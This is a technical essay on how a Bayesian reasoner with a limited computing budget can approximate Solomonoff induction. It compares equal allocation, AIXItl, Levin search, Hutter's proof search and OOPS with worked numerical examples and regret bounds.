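# How many hypotheses to test and how long to run each: Bayesian prediction with limited computing time

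## What must a Bayesian reasoner with limited time decide before it predicts?

In Bayesian prediction, a reasoner lists some hypotheses, gives each a prior weight, revises the weights as observations come in, and forecasts by averaging the hypotheses' forecasts in proportion to their current weights. Bayes's rule determines how to revise the weights, but not which hypotheses to list or what weights to start with. Philosophers call this gap the problem of the priors.

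The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every computer program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs more weight. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* dates his first report of the idea to November 1960 and describes it as a way past serious problems in applying Bayes's rule to statistics. The method, now called Solomonoff induction, can learn any pattern that a computer can generate, but no computer can carry it out. Before it predicts, a reasoner with limited computing time must decide how many programs to examine and how long to run each one.

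### Three hypotheses and a forecast

A hypothesis here is a program that predicts what comes next by outputting a sequence of data, or probabilities for the data. Suppose the data are bits, a program of L bits gets a prior weight of $2^{-L}$, and the reasoner has observed 0, 1, 0. It has only three hypotheses, whose lengths are made up for this example.

| Hypothesis | Length | Prior weight | Weight after 0, 1, 0 | Probability it gives to a 1 next |
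|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros for ever | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/2 |

Each observation multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to it. The program that outputs only zeros assigned the second bit probability zero, so its weight falls to zero and stays there. The alternating program predicted all three bits correctly and keeps its whole weight, while the fair coin assigned each bit probability 1/2 and keeps an eighth of its weight. The remaining two weights are now in the ratio 4 to 1, so the reasoner assigns probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9 to the next bit being 1.

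If the next bit is 0 instead, only the coin hypothesis remains. From then on, the reasoner will give each bit a probability of one half, even if the sequence keeps repeating 0, 1, 0, 0, because reweighting can't add a hypothesis to the list.

### Every program at once

Solomonoff's remedy is to leave nothing off the list. The universal prior gives a string x the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}$$

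in the notation that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use. Here U is a fixed universal computer and |p| is the length of program p in bits. The sum counts only minimal programs, meaning those that would no longer output x if they lost bits from their end. M(x) is then the probability that U outputs something beginning with x when fair coin flips supply its program.

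In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) derive the factor $2^{-|p|}$, which favours short programs, from indifference among programs of equal length. They give every program of exactly ℓ bits the same weight, $2^{-\ell}$. A program that needs only |p| bits can be followed by any padding, so it appears $2^{\ell-|p|}$ times in this collection, and its copies have a total weight of $2^{\ell-|p|} \times 2^{-\ell} = 2^{-|p|}$. This total does not depend on ℓ, so ℓ can grow without limit.

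U must be a monotone machine, which reads its program and writes its output in one direction only, so it can never take back a bit it has written. M is a semimeasure, which resembles a probability distribution except that M(x0) + M(x1) may be less than M(x), because some programs output x and then nothing more.

The forecast that bit b follows x is M(xb)/M(x). This is the weighted vote from the table, taken over every program. If the forecasts for 0 and 1 sum to less than 1, Solomonoff's normalisation scales them up to sum to 1 and keeps their ratio. Leike and Hutter point out that the normalised version predicts just as well, because it never falls below M.

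All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine U. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the standard example of why this is a worry. On a natural machine, the shortest program for endless zeros is shorter than the shortest one for ten zeros followed by ones, but on an unnatural machine it is longer. This matters in practice for a reasoner with little time, because a search that starts with the short programs will start with different programs on a different machine.

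### The guarantee

The case for M rests on a bound that takes a few lines to derive. Score each forecast by log loss: if the outcome that occurred had probability q, the penalty is −ln q. Suppose that some program p* outputs exactly the sequence that the reasoner is watching. The probabilities that M gave to the first n bits multiply to

$$\frac{M(x_1)}{M(\epsilon)} \times \frac{M(x_1x_2)}{M(x_1)} \times \dots \times \frac{M(x_1 \dots x_n)}{M(x_1 \dots x_{n-1})} = \frac{M(x_1 \dots x_n)}{M(\epsilon)}$$

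where ε is the empty string and M(ε) is at most 1. The total loss is therefore at most −ln M(x₁…xₙ). Now p* outputs those n bits, however large n is, so p* (or an opening stretch of it that already suffices) contributes at least $2^{-|p^*|}$ to the sum that defines M. Hence

$$\text{total log loss} \le |p^*| \ln 2.$$

Since p* predicts perfectly and has no loss, this is also a bound on regret, a predictor's extra loss compared with another predictor. For a true program of 100 bits, the bound is about 69.3. Each forecast that gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less adds at least ln 2 to the loss, so the reasoner can make at most 100 such forecasts, even in an infinite sequence.

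The same arithmetic applies to the table. If the bits alternate forever and the reasoner first rescales its three prior weights to sum to 1, its total loss rises towards ln 5 (about 1.61) without exceeding it. This is below the bound for a 3-bit program, which is 3 ln 2 (about 2.08).

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a more general form. For any weighted mixture of hypotheses and any sequence, the regret relative to hypothesis i is at most −ln w(i), where w(i) is its prior weight. The proof is one line, because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. It does not require hypothesis i to be true or the weights to favour short programs. Sterkenburg uses this last point to argue against the usual appeal to Occam's razor, saying that M is reliable because it keeps a fixed share of weight for every hypothesis in its class, and that it is unclear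 what simplicity adds. In the bound, a preference for short programs affects only the size of the constant, −ln w(i).

Rathmanner and Hutter report a similar result for random data. If a computable probability distribution generates the bits, the expected squared differences between M's forecasts and the true probabilities have a finite sum, roughly ln 2 times the length of the shortest description of that distribution. They note that bounds on totals do not limit the error of the n-th forecast in particular. The theorem is therefore less useful to a reasoner who must make one important forecast by a deadline than to one who is judged on total error over an endless series of forecasts.

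All of this requires the sum to always include the weight of p*. If a reasoner skips p* or stops running it too early, the sum loses that weight and the bound no longer applies.

### Why nobody can run the ideal

There are infinitely many programs, so no finite computation can run them all. A program that has written nothing for a million steps may write its first bit on the next step or never write one, and Alan Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can tell which in every case.

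A computer can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever a program p finishes outputting x. Leike and Hutter note that this yields lower bounds on M(x) that never decrease. The forecast is harder to approximate because it is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). As the reasoner finds more programs, both M(x1) and M(x) go up, so the ratio can move either way. It eventually settles on the right value, but the reasoner cannot tell when it has. Sterkenburg observes that a later estimate of M(x) is never worse than an earlier one, but the reasoner has no such assurance for the forecast.

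No algorithm can compute M, as Leike and Hutter show by contradiction. If M were computable, a program could calculate its forecasts and, at each step, output a bit to which M assigns probability at most one half. After t bits, M would have assigned the sequence a weight of at most $2^{-t}$. But a program of fixed length generates the sequence, so its weight can never fall below a fixed positive number, which contradicts the first bound once t is large enough. Sterkenburg traces this type of proof to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The same method shows that every computable predictor has some computable sequence on which its loss grows without limit.

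A reasoner who approximates M and stops by some computable rule therefore no longer has a universal method. Sterkenburg argues that the advice to approximate the ideal is very weak, because the theory does not specify which approximations are better in the short term. That seems right about the classical theorems, which concern what happens in the limit, so the short-term question is worth asking separately.

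### The budget

Let B be the budget, the total number of computing steps available before a prediction is due. If the reasoner examines N hypotheses and runs each for T steps, then

$$N \times T \le B.$$

N is the breadth of the search and T is the run length. Run lengths may also differ between programs. In Leonid Levin's allocation, for example, a program of L bits gets a share of time proportional to $2^{-L}$. The total number of steps still must not exceed B.

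Allowing longer programs quickly reduces the time available for each, because the number of programs doubles with every added bit of length. With a budget of $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion, and every bit string counted as a program, the reasoner can run each of the roughly one million strings of up to 19 bits for about a million steps. If it extends the search to 29 bits, there are about a billion strings, and it can run each for only 1,024 steps. If the machine writes at most one bit per step, no hypothesis can then reproduce more than 1,023 observations and still have a step left to make a prediction. Doubling the budget allows either one more bit of program length or twice as many steps per program.

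The simplest way to handle this constraint comes from Charlie Steiner, a physicist by training who wrote on the forum LessWrong as Manfred. In *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* (2014), he proposed checking programs but ignoring the result of any that exceed a time limit, so that the reasoner in effect draws its hypotheses from programs that stay within the limit. He restated the scheme in *Limited agents need approximate induction* (2015) as searching through many hypotheses from some simple set, instead of all hypotheses, and stopping each run at a limit. A commenter on the 2014 post noted that the time limit removes both obstacles, the undecidability of whether a program halts and the infinite number of programs.

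Steiner called this the naivest approach, guaranteed to work only in the limit of large computing power, and he expected it to fail to make progress on fifty years of stock prices. In the 2014 post he also pointed out that the restriction is not Bayesian, because the reasoner ignores slow programs without having learned anything to suggest that the true program is fast. The regret bound still holds, by the same one-line proof, for every program that delivers its output in time, but the reasoner has no bound against the others. Steiner doesn't specify in either post how large the simple set should be or where the time limit should fall.

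### Three aims that pull apart

How a reasoner should divide its computing time between testing more hypotheses and running each one longer depends on its goal. Discussions of induction with limited computing time tend to treat several different goals as if they were the same.

One aim is to find the true program, p*. Partial success is impossible, because the search must both include p* and run it long enough to produce its output. Suppose that p* has 25 bits and needs 100,000 steps, and that the reasoner divides its $2^{40}$ steps equally among all programs up to some length. If it admits programs of up to 25 bits, each gets about 16,000 steps, which is too few. If it stops at 22 bits, each gets about 131,000 steps, which is enough for p*, but p* is excluded. No equal division both includes p* and gives it enough steps. Even if the reasoner ran p* to the end, it could not be certain that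 p* was the true program, since other programs may agree with all the data so far and differ from p* later.

Predicting well is easier than finding the true program. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that only the forecasts matter for decisions, not the models behind them. The reasoner doesn't need to distinguish between two programs that agree on the next bit, and a short program that is usually right may do nearly as well as a long one that is always right. In the example just given, the reasoner that stops at 22 bits misses the true program, but its regret is at most 22 ln 2, about 15.2, against every program of that length or less that finishes in time. The weights also affect which programs are worth running. A 30-bit program has about a millionth of the weight of a 10-bit program, so leaving one out hardly changes the forecast. But there are about a million times as many 30-bit programs, so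 as a group they may matter.

Sometimes the set of hypotheses comes with the problem, and the task is to choose the best one. The reasoner then only has to decide how long to run each hypothesis. In 2014 Steiner leaned towards this aim, drawing on probably approximately correct learning, a branch of machine learning theory. According to its theorems, if a learner can search a hypothesis space completely and has enough randomly sampled data, the hypothesis that fits the data best is very likely close to the best one in the space, whether or not the space contains the truth. Steiner preferred this to a guarantee of finding the one true answer in finite time, but admitted that a sequence of observations is not a random sample. Complete search is the harder condition for a reasoner with limited time, because it requires a finished run, or at least a reliable score, for every hypothesis.

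## How do the classical schemes divide time among programs?

The plainest division of the budget is equal allocation, in which every program of up to L bits runs for T steps, as in the examples with $2^{40}$ steps and in Steiner's naive scheme. If every bit string counts as a program, there are $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^L = 2^{L+1}-2$ of them, so the cost is

$$(2^{L+1} - 2) \times T \approx 2^{L+1}\,T \text{ steps.}$$

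The reasoner finds a true program p* that needs t steps only if |p*| ≤ L and t ≤ T. The programs of exactly L bits make up just over half of the list, so they take just over half of the computing time.

### AIXItl

The best-known scheme related to equal allocation is AIXItl, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed for an agent that acts as well as predicts. It is based on AIXI, an ideal agent that forecasts with a version of Solomonoff's prior and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter proposed a limited version in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It runs only programs of up to l bits, each for at most t steps per cycle. A cycle is one action followed by one observation.

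Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) gives the full procedure for AIXItl. Its programs are policies, which choose actions, whereas a hypothesis only predicts. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. If a program exceeds its t steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its estimate to zero. Each cycle takes on the order of $t \times 2^l$ steps, so with l = 30 and t = 1,000, each action takes about a trillion steps.

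Under this procedure, a bad program could win every time by outputting an enormous estimate. The agent can't check the estimate, because the reward lies in the future. Hutter therefore admits a program only if a proof of at most a chosen length shows that its estimate never exceeds the reward expected from following it under the universal prior. No program can compute this expected reward exactly, but programs can approximate it from below as closely as one likes, so some good programs can still meet the requirement.

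AIXItl searches for proofs once, before the first cycle. It tries every string of $l_P$ bits as a possible proof, which takes on the order of $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$ steps. Hutter concedes that this search typically takes much longer than all the later computation, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. He also acknowledges that the method excludes programs that act well but cannot justify their choices in time.

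In a short Alignment Forum wiki entry, Yudkowsky defines AIXItl as AIXI restricted to hypotheses of bounded length and running time. He notes that this replaces an infinite computer with a finite one that is still too large to physically exist. His definition shows how time is divided but omits the proofs, which take up most of the computation by Hutter's own estimate.

### Levin search

Equal allocation requires the reasoner to guess two numbers, the length of the true program and its running time. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search that needs neither guess. Levin later connected this search with his excitement about work by Andrei Kolmogorov and, independently, Solomonoff, who had used a universal computer to define the information content of data. Levin noticed that a similar construction gave a search method that was optimal up to a constant factor.

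The search proceeds in phases. In the form that Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe, phase i runs every program p of up to i bits for

$$2^{\,i-|p|} \text{ steps.}$$

In phase i, a program of i bits gets one step, a program of i − 1 bits gets two, and a program of one bit gets $2^{i-1}$. If no program succeeds, the next phase restarts every program with twice as many steps and adds the programs that are one bit longer.

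A program that needs t steps succeeds in phase i exactly when its allowance is large enough:

$$t \le 2^{\,i-|p|} \iff \log_2 t \le i-|p| \iff |p| + \log_2 t \le i.$$

Filan and colleagues call the sum |p| + log₂ t the Kt-cost of the computation. One extra bit of length adds as much to the Kt-cost as doubling the running time. The search reaches every program as soon as the phase number is at least its Kt-cost. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps and a 10-bit program that needs $2^{20}$ steps both have a Kt-cost of 30, so both first succeed in phase 30.

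The Kt complexity of a string x is the lowest Kt-cost of any program that outputs x. It is computable, unlike the length of the shortest program for x. Once the reasoner has found one program that outputs x, any program with a lower Kt-cost must be shorter than a known number of bits and finish within a known number of steps, so there are only finitely many runs to check.

### What the phases cost

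In phase i there are $2^\ell$ programs of each length ℓ, and each runs for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. Together the programs of one length therefore use $2^\ell \times 2^{i-\ell} = 2^i$ steps, whichever length it is. There are i lengths, so

$$\text{cost of phase } i = i\,2^i.$$

Levin's scheme thus divides each phase equally among lengths, and then equally among the programs of each length.

To add up the first k phases, let S be the sum of $i\,2^i$ from i = 1 to k. Doubling S moves every term up by one power of two. Subtracting the original sum then leaves

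$$S = 2S - S = k\,2^{k+1} - (2^1 + 2^2 + \dots + 2^k) = 2^{k+1}(k-1) + 2,$$

which is the total that Filan and colleagues give.

The program of 25 bits and 100,000 steps that no equal division of $2^{40}$ steps could find has a Kt-cost of about 41.6, so Levin search finds it in phase 42. That phase alone takes $42 \times 2^{42}$ steps, 168 times the budget. A reasoner who knew the program's length and running time in advance could set L = 25 and T = 100,000 and would need only about six times the budget. In general, if the search succeeds in phase i, that phase takes between about i/2 and i times as many steps as equal allocation with the right limits. This increase is modest compared with the harm of guessing badly, because equal allocation with the wrong limits never finds the program.

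The factor i disappears from these formulas if the programs are prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the values of $2^{-|p|}$ over all such programs sum to at most 1. Since phase i gives each program $2^i \times 2^{-|p|}$ steps, the whole phase takes at most $2^i$ steps, and all phases up to k together take fewer than $2^{k+1}$.

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, uses this to bound the total search time by $2^{|p|+1} \times t$, where $t$ includes the time to check the answer. He credits the proof to Solomonoff. The derivation assumes that the successful run exactly fills its allowance. If the run was slightly too long for the previous phase, it uses only a little over half of its final allowance, and the bound should be $2^{|p|+2} \times t$. Either way, the multiplier depends on the program's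 length, not the problem's size.

Prefix-free programs save less than they appear to, because each program needs extra bits to mark its own end. Filan and colleagues mention a prefix-free code that writes a number n in about 2 log₂ n bits. Suppose a 16-bit program runs for a single step. If every string counts as a program, the search finds it in phase 16, after $16 \times 2^{16} = 2^{20}$ steps. If the program must begin with its length in this code, it grows by 8 bits. The search then finds it in phase 24, which may take up to $2^{24}$ steps, or 16 times as many. A language that uses fewer bits to mark the ends of its programs does better.

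### An example with about a million steps

Suppose the reasoner has $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) steps and every bit string counts as a program. Under equal allocation, it can run all 1,022 programs of 1 to 9 bits for 1,026 steps each, with four steps left over. Levin's phase 16 uses all $16 \times 2^{16} = 2^{20}$ steps. It gives each 3-bit program 8,192 steps, each 6-bit program 1,024, each 9-bit program 128 and each 12-bit program 16.

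| True program | Equal allocation gives it | Levin's phase 16 gives it | Which scheme finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits, needs 5,000 steps | 1,026 steps | 8,192 steps | Levin |
| 6 bits, needs 1,000 steps | 1,026 steps | 1,024 steps | Both |
| 9 bits, needs 1,000 steps | 1,026 steps | 128 steps | Equal allocation |
| 12 bits, needs 10 steps | None | 16 steps | Levin |
| 12 bits, needs 100 steps | None | 16 steps | Neither |

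Levin's scheme gives each program of up to 5 bits more time than equal allocation does, and only Levin's scheme runs programs of 10 to 16 bits. Equal allocation gives more time to each program of 6 to 9 bits, though only two steps more at 6 bits. It uses 525,312 steps, half of its total, on the 9-bit programs and only 8,208 on the 3-bit ones. Phase 16 of Levin's scheme uses 65,536 steps on each program length.

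The reasoner could choose a different limit for equal allocation. With L = 12, each of 8,190 programs gets 128 steps. That is enough for both 12-bit programs in the table but not for the other three, two of which need 1,000 steps and one 5,000.

The comparison so far assumes that the reasoner goes straight to phase 16, which it can do if it knows its budget. A reasoner who doesn't know when time will run out has to start at phase 1. All sixteen phases together cost

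$$2^{17} \times 15 + 2 = 1{,}966{,}082 \text{ steps,}$$

which is 1.875 times the cost of phase 16 alone. The ratio is always below 2. Dividing the total for k phases by $k\,2^k$ gives $2 - 2/k + 2/(k\,2^k)$, and for every k above 1 the last term is smaller than 2/k. All the repeated work in the earlier phases therefore costs less than the final phase does.

If the reasoner starts at phase 1 and has exactly $2^{20}$ steps, it completes phase 15 after 917,506 of them. The remaining 131,070 are two too few to give the 1-bit and 2-bit programs their full time in phase 16. In practice, not knowing the deadline therefore halves the run length guaranteed to most programs.

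The simplest way to avoid the restarts is much slower. In SIMPLE, a scheme from Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reports that if program k needs t steps, SIMPLE takes at most $2^k t + 2^{k-1}$, where k is the program's position in the list, not its length. In a list ordered by length, 510 strings come before the first 9-bit string, so that string's running time is multiplied by $2^{511}$. Hutter adds that Levin search is itself on SIMPLE's list, so in the limit SIMPLE is slower than Levin search only by a constant factor. He still recommends Levin's phases in practice because that constant is large.

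Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who worked with Hutter, stated the principle behind Levin's division for any prior. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004), calls a searcher bias-optimal if, within any total time $T_{max}$, it solves every problem that has a solution p whose running and testing time is at most

$$P(p) \times T_{max},$$

where P(p) is the program's prior probability. If the searcher can only guarantee this for runs n times shorter, it is n-bias-optimal. A practical case is a choice between two search methods that seem equally promising. Running both in parallel at half speed takes at most twice as long as the better one would have taken alone, apart from some overhead. The definition sets a standard of proportion between time and probability. Whether proportion also gives the best chance of success within a fixed budget depends on what the reasoner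 knows about running times.

### Why a search can stop and a forecast cannot

Levin designed his search for problems whose answers are easy to check. Hutter describes them as inversion problems, where the task is to find some y with g(y) = x, given a target x and a function g that is quick to compute. Factoring a large number is an example, because anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. The search must check each program's output because an arbitrary program could output anything, and Levin's bound counts the time spent checking as part of the program's running time. The search stops at the first answer that passes, regardless of how many other programs would have found the same answer or a different correct one.

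A reasoner can treat part of prediction as a search of this kind by looking for a program whose output begins with the data so far. Checking the output takes one comparison per bit. But the check covers only past data, so programs that pass can still disagree about the next bit.

Suppose that program A has 10 bits and, within 16 steps, reproduces the data and outputs a 1 next. Program B has 8 bits and also reproduces the data, but it needs 1,000 steps and outputs a 0 next. A's Kt-cost is 14 and B's is just under 18, so Levin search stops at A in phase 14. But B has four times A's weight under the universal prior, so a reasoner who had run both would give a 0 a probability of 0.8. A reasoner who stops at A and predicts a 1 with certainty has an infinite log loss if the next bit is 0.

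A predictor therefore has to finish the phase and take a weighted vote among all the programs that fit. After phase i, the vote includes every fitting program with a Kt-cost of up to i. In the example, the reasoner must continue to phase 18 to include B, which raises the total from 425,986 steps to 8,912,898, about 21 times as many. Phase 18 may also be too early to stop, because a 5-bit program that produces its output in phase 30 would outweigh A and B together. Filan and colleagues study speed priors, which reduce the weight of such slow programs from the start.

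Equal allocation needs less adjustment for prediction, because it has no early stopping point to remove. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* includes a mixture of this type:

$$\xi^{tl}(x) = \sum_{\rho} 2^{-|\rho|}\,\rho(x),$$

where ρ ranges over the probability distributions that a program of at most l bits can compute within t steps. By the regret bound for mixtures, the result predicts nearly as well as any single distribution in that range. For a binary sequence of k bits, the cost is of order $k \times t \times 2^l$. Hutter calls this a weighted majority, in contrast to the best vote of AIXItl, where a single program determines the action. He turned to the best vote because, for an agent that plans ahead, the weighted majority guarantees superiority only over agents that plan by brute force. His example is chess, where a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time is very poor.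 A predictor of single bits does not plan, so this objection doesn't apply to it, and it has no need of AIXItl's expensive proofs.

### Proofs in place of runs

Levin search is slow because it runs many wrong programs, and the multiplier $2^{|p|}$ applies to every problem it solves. Hutter (2002) replaced most of those runs with a search for proofs. The method starts from a program p* that computes the right answers, perhaps very slowly, or from a formal specification of them. It then looks for a faster program that provably computes the same answers.

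Hutter's algorithm runs three processes in parallel. The first uses 10% of the time to go through all possible proofs in a formal system, looking for a proof that some program p gives the same output as p* on every input and never takes longer than a bound $t_p$. The second also uses 10%, and calculates these bounds for the current input x, dividing its time among them as Levin search does. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest bound found so far. It runs the program for 1 step, then restarts it for 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching to a faster program before each restart if one has been found.

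For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \times \text{time}(t_p(x)) + c_p,$$

where time($t_p(x)$) is the time needed to calculate the bound itself. The factor 5 comes from the doubling. The last run may have an allowance of up to twice $t_p(x)$, and the earlier, shorter runs together cost about as much again, which makes four times $t_p(x)$. Since these runs receive only 80% of the machine's time, the total is 4/0.8 = 5.

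Matrix multiplication illustrates the theorem. The usual method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about $2n^3$ operations, and a cleverer method takes a constant times $n^{2.81}$. When Hutter wrote, nobody knew whether a method existed that took only $n^2 \log n$ operations. If one did exist and had a suitable proof, his algorithm would already take at most 5 times as long as that method, plus a constant, even though nobody had discovered it.

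The constants are where the cost has gone. Hutter gives

$$d_p = 40 \times 2^{|p|+|t_p|}, \qquad c_p = 40 \times 2^{|f|+1} \times O(|f|^2),$$

where |f| is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of text, makes $c_p$ larger than $10^{302}$ even before the quadratic factor. Schmidhuber regards both this method and Levin's as, in effect, academic exercises, and quotes Levin's remark that "Only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite." Hutter himself calls his bounds on the constants tremendous. He hoped that better theorem provers than blind enumeration would reduce them, and pointed out that Levin search had already worked on some machine learning problems despite its own huge factor.

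The proof search doesn't depend on the input, so the algorithm can save its progress and resume the search the next time it evaluates the same function. It therefore spends the time in the additive constant only once, which would suit a reasoner who makes an endless series of forecasts better than one with a single deadline.

Chedid tries to remove the constant by searching the proofs in Levin's phases, and claims a running time of $t_p(x)$ times a factor of order |f|². But his calculation assumes that the search ends by the time its limit reaches $t_p(x)$, and his algorithm can't write out a proof of |f| bits until that limit reaches $|f| \times 2^{|f|}$. The assumption therefore fails for any input that the fast program could handle sooner, so his result still seems to depend on the huge constant.

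Hutter's method also has limits that better constants would not remove. It excludes correct programs that have no proof of correctness. If a program has a proof but no quickly computable bound on its running time, the running time itself can serve as the bound, but then the multiplier becomes $5 + d_p$, which is as impractically large as Levin's. The method also doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

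Hutter's algorithm can't be applied to Solomonoff's ideal forecast, because no program p* computes it. A program can compute an equal-allocation forecast with fixed L and T, so Hutter's algorithm could look for a provably equivalent, faster program and deliver the same forecast sooner. The reasoner would still have to choose L and T beforehand.

As a corollary of the theorem, Hutter proves that, among programs with the required proofs, some program is both nearly as short as possible and as fast as any other, up to the factor of 5 and the constants. To build it, he takes the shortest program that is provably equivalent to p* and adds his search algorithm, which has a fixed length. Fast methods are often long and intricate, but the short program finds one when it runs, so limiting program length causes little loss of speed in the limit of large inputs. With only a million steps, however, the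 short program would use them all looking for proofs.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin's search and Hutter's both start each new problem without reusing anything from earlier ones. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, applies Levin search to a series of tasks and permanently stores each program that succeeds. On the next task, it spends half of its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one. It spends the other half on new programs, which can still call the stored code or copy and edit it. If the old solutions are useless for the new task, this split lengthens the search by at most a factor of 2, on top of another factor of 2 from repeatedly doubling the time limit.

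Schmidhuber tested OOPS on two sets of thirty tasks. The first was to write k ones followed by k twos, for each k up to 30, which OOPS learned to do in about 0.3 days on a personal computer. The second was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days, OOPS found a program that solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves. Reusing its solution to the first set of tasks made the search about 1,000 times faster.

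Under Levin's division, a program that runs 1,000 times faster can be about 10 bits longer and still finish at about the same point in the search, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Chedid credits a 1985 report by Solomonoff with the idea of writing new programs as lists of references to old solutions. A reference can be much shorter than the code it stands for, and each bit saved doubles the program's share of the time.

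The experiment is encouraging but narrow. Schmidhuber chose the programming language, supplied instructions suited to the puzzle, and put the simpler recursive task first. Reusing code also changes which programs count as short. At the start this depends on the choice of universal machine, but it gradually comes to depend on the series of tasks as well. Schmidhuber expects useful pieces of old code to become harder to find as more programs are stored. A reference to one of a thousand stored programs takes about 10 bits if all are equally likely, which would cancel the whole gain from the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

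## What is lost when a run is cut off?

Whichever scheme a reasoner uses, a deadline makes it stop some programs before they have delivered any output. If it runs every program of up to L bits for T steps, it replaces M(x) with the truncated prior

$$M_{L,T}(x) = \sum_{\substack{|p| \le L,\; U(p) \text{ begins with } x \\ \text{within } T \text{ steps}}} 2^{-|p|}.$$

This is Solomonoff's sum without the long programs and the slow ones. Levin's phases replace the separate limits on program length and running time with the single condition |p| + log₂ t ≤ i.

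Raising L or T can only add terms, so M_{L,T}(x) never falls, and it rises towards M(x) as both limits grow. But no computable rule can take any string x and any tolerance and return values of L and T that bring the sum within that tolerance of M(x). A program could use such a rule to calculate M to any accuracy, which is impossible because M is not computable.

It would help to know what the length limit costs by itself. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) includes a theorem about programs that output exactly x and halt. It claims that, of the total weight of such programs, those at least k bits longer than the shortest have at most a constant times $2^{-k}$. The printed proof does not establish this. Let K be the length of the shortest program for x. The proof bounds the number of b-bit programs for x by $c_2 2^{b-K}$ and their total weight from below by $c_1 2^{-K}$. The share of the b-bit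 programs is then at most

$$\frac{c_2\,2^{b-K} \times 2^{-b}}{c_1\,2^{-K}} = \frac{c_2}{c_1},$$

and b has cancelled, so the bound does not shrink as programs get longer.

The claim itself is false for universal machines because their programs can be padded. For any program p, there are programs that do what p does but first read j more bits and ignore them. There are $2^j$ ways to fill in the ignored bits, and each resulting program has its weight divided by $2^j$, so the two effects cancel. The padded programs together weigh less than p only because they must also state j, which takes about 2 log₂ j bits plus a constant. For j = 20, their total weight is about 1/400 of p's, up to a constant factor, while the theorem would limit it to about a millionth. The total weight of long programs does fall with length, but much more slowly than their individual weights.

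A time limit can do more damage, because the program it removes may be the shortest of all the programs that fit the data.

### Forecasts can get worse before they get better

The normalised forecast for a 1 is $M_{L,T}(x1)$ divided by the sum of $M_{L,T}(x1)$ and $M_{L,T}(x0)$. This forecast can get worse during a search even though neither mass moves away from its true value. Suppose that the true mass is 0.10 for each continuation, so the ideal forecast is 0.5. After a short search, the reasoner has found programs with a total mass of 0.05 for each continuation, and its forecast happens to be correct at 0.5. A longer search brings the masses to 0.09 for a 1 and 0.05 for a 0, and the forecast moves to 0.09/0.14, about 0.64. It returns to 0.5 only when the slower programs that predict a 0 have finished.

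Leike and Hutter worked out how uncomputable the forecast is. They call M(x) lower semicomputable because a program can output lower bounds that rise toward it. The forecast is only limit computable, since a program's guesses may approach it from either side. They compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer of unknown accuracy.

The proof that the forecast has no rising lower bounds of this kind uses a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it. Infinitely often, M gives the repeated bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If rising lower bounds existed, a second predictor could use M's forecasts for the odd bits and give every repeat a probability of 1. This predictor would be lower semicomputable, and for any such predictor, M assigns every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the weight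 that the predictor assigns. But on this sequence, M's weight divided by the second predictor's is the product of M's probabilities for the repeats, which falls to zero and so contradicts that bound.

Excluding programs that eventually stop making predictions, and counting only those that write forever, makes the prior harder to compute. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines the resulting prior is not even limit computable. They construct programs that write a short string and then add one bit each time a search succeeds. Such a program writes forever only if every search in an infinite sequence succeeds, and no computable series of guesses about whether this happens settles on the right answer in every case.

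### An honest interval for the forecast

A reasoner that stops early can still state how far its forecast might be from the ideal. Let a be the weight of the programs that have reproduced the data and then output a 1, and b the weight of those that have reproduced it and then output a 0. Let u be the unresolved mass, the weight of the programs that might still do either because they are still running or were too long for the search. The ideal probability that the next bit is a 1 then lies between a/(a + b + u) and (a + u)/(a + b + u).

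Suppose that an amount v of the unresolved mass eventually supports a 1 and an amount w supports a 0, where v + w is at most u. The ideal forecast is then

$$\frac{a+v}{a+b+v+w}.$$

This is lowest when all of u supports a 0 and highest when all of it supports a 1. Hence

$$\frac{a}{a+b+u} \;\le\; P(1) \;\le\; \frac{a+u}{a+b+u}.$$

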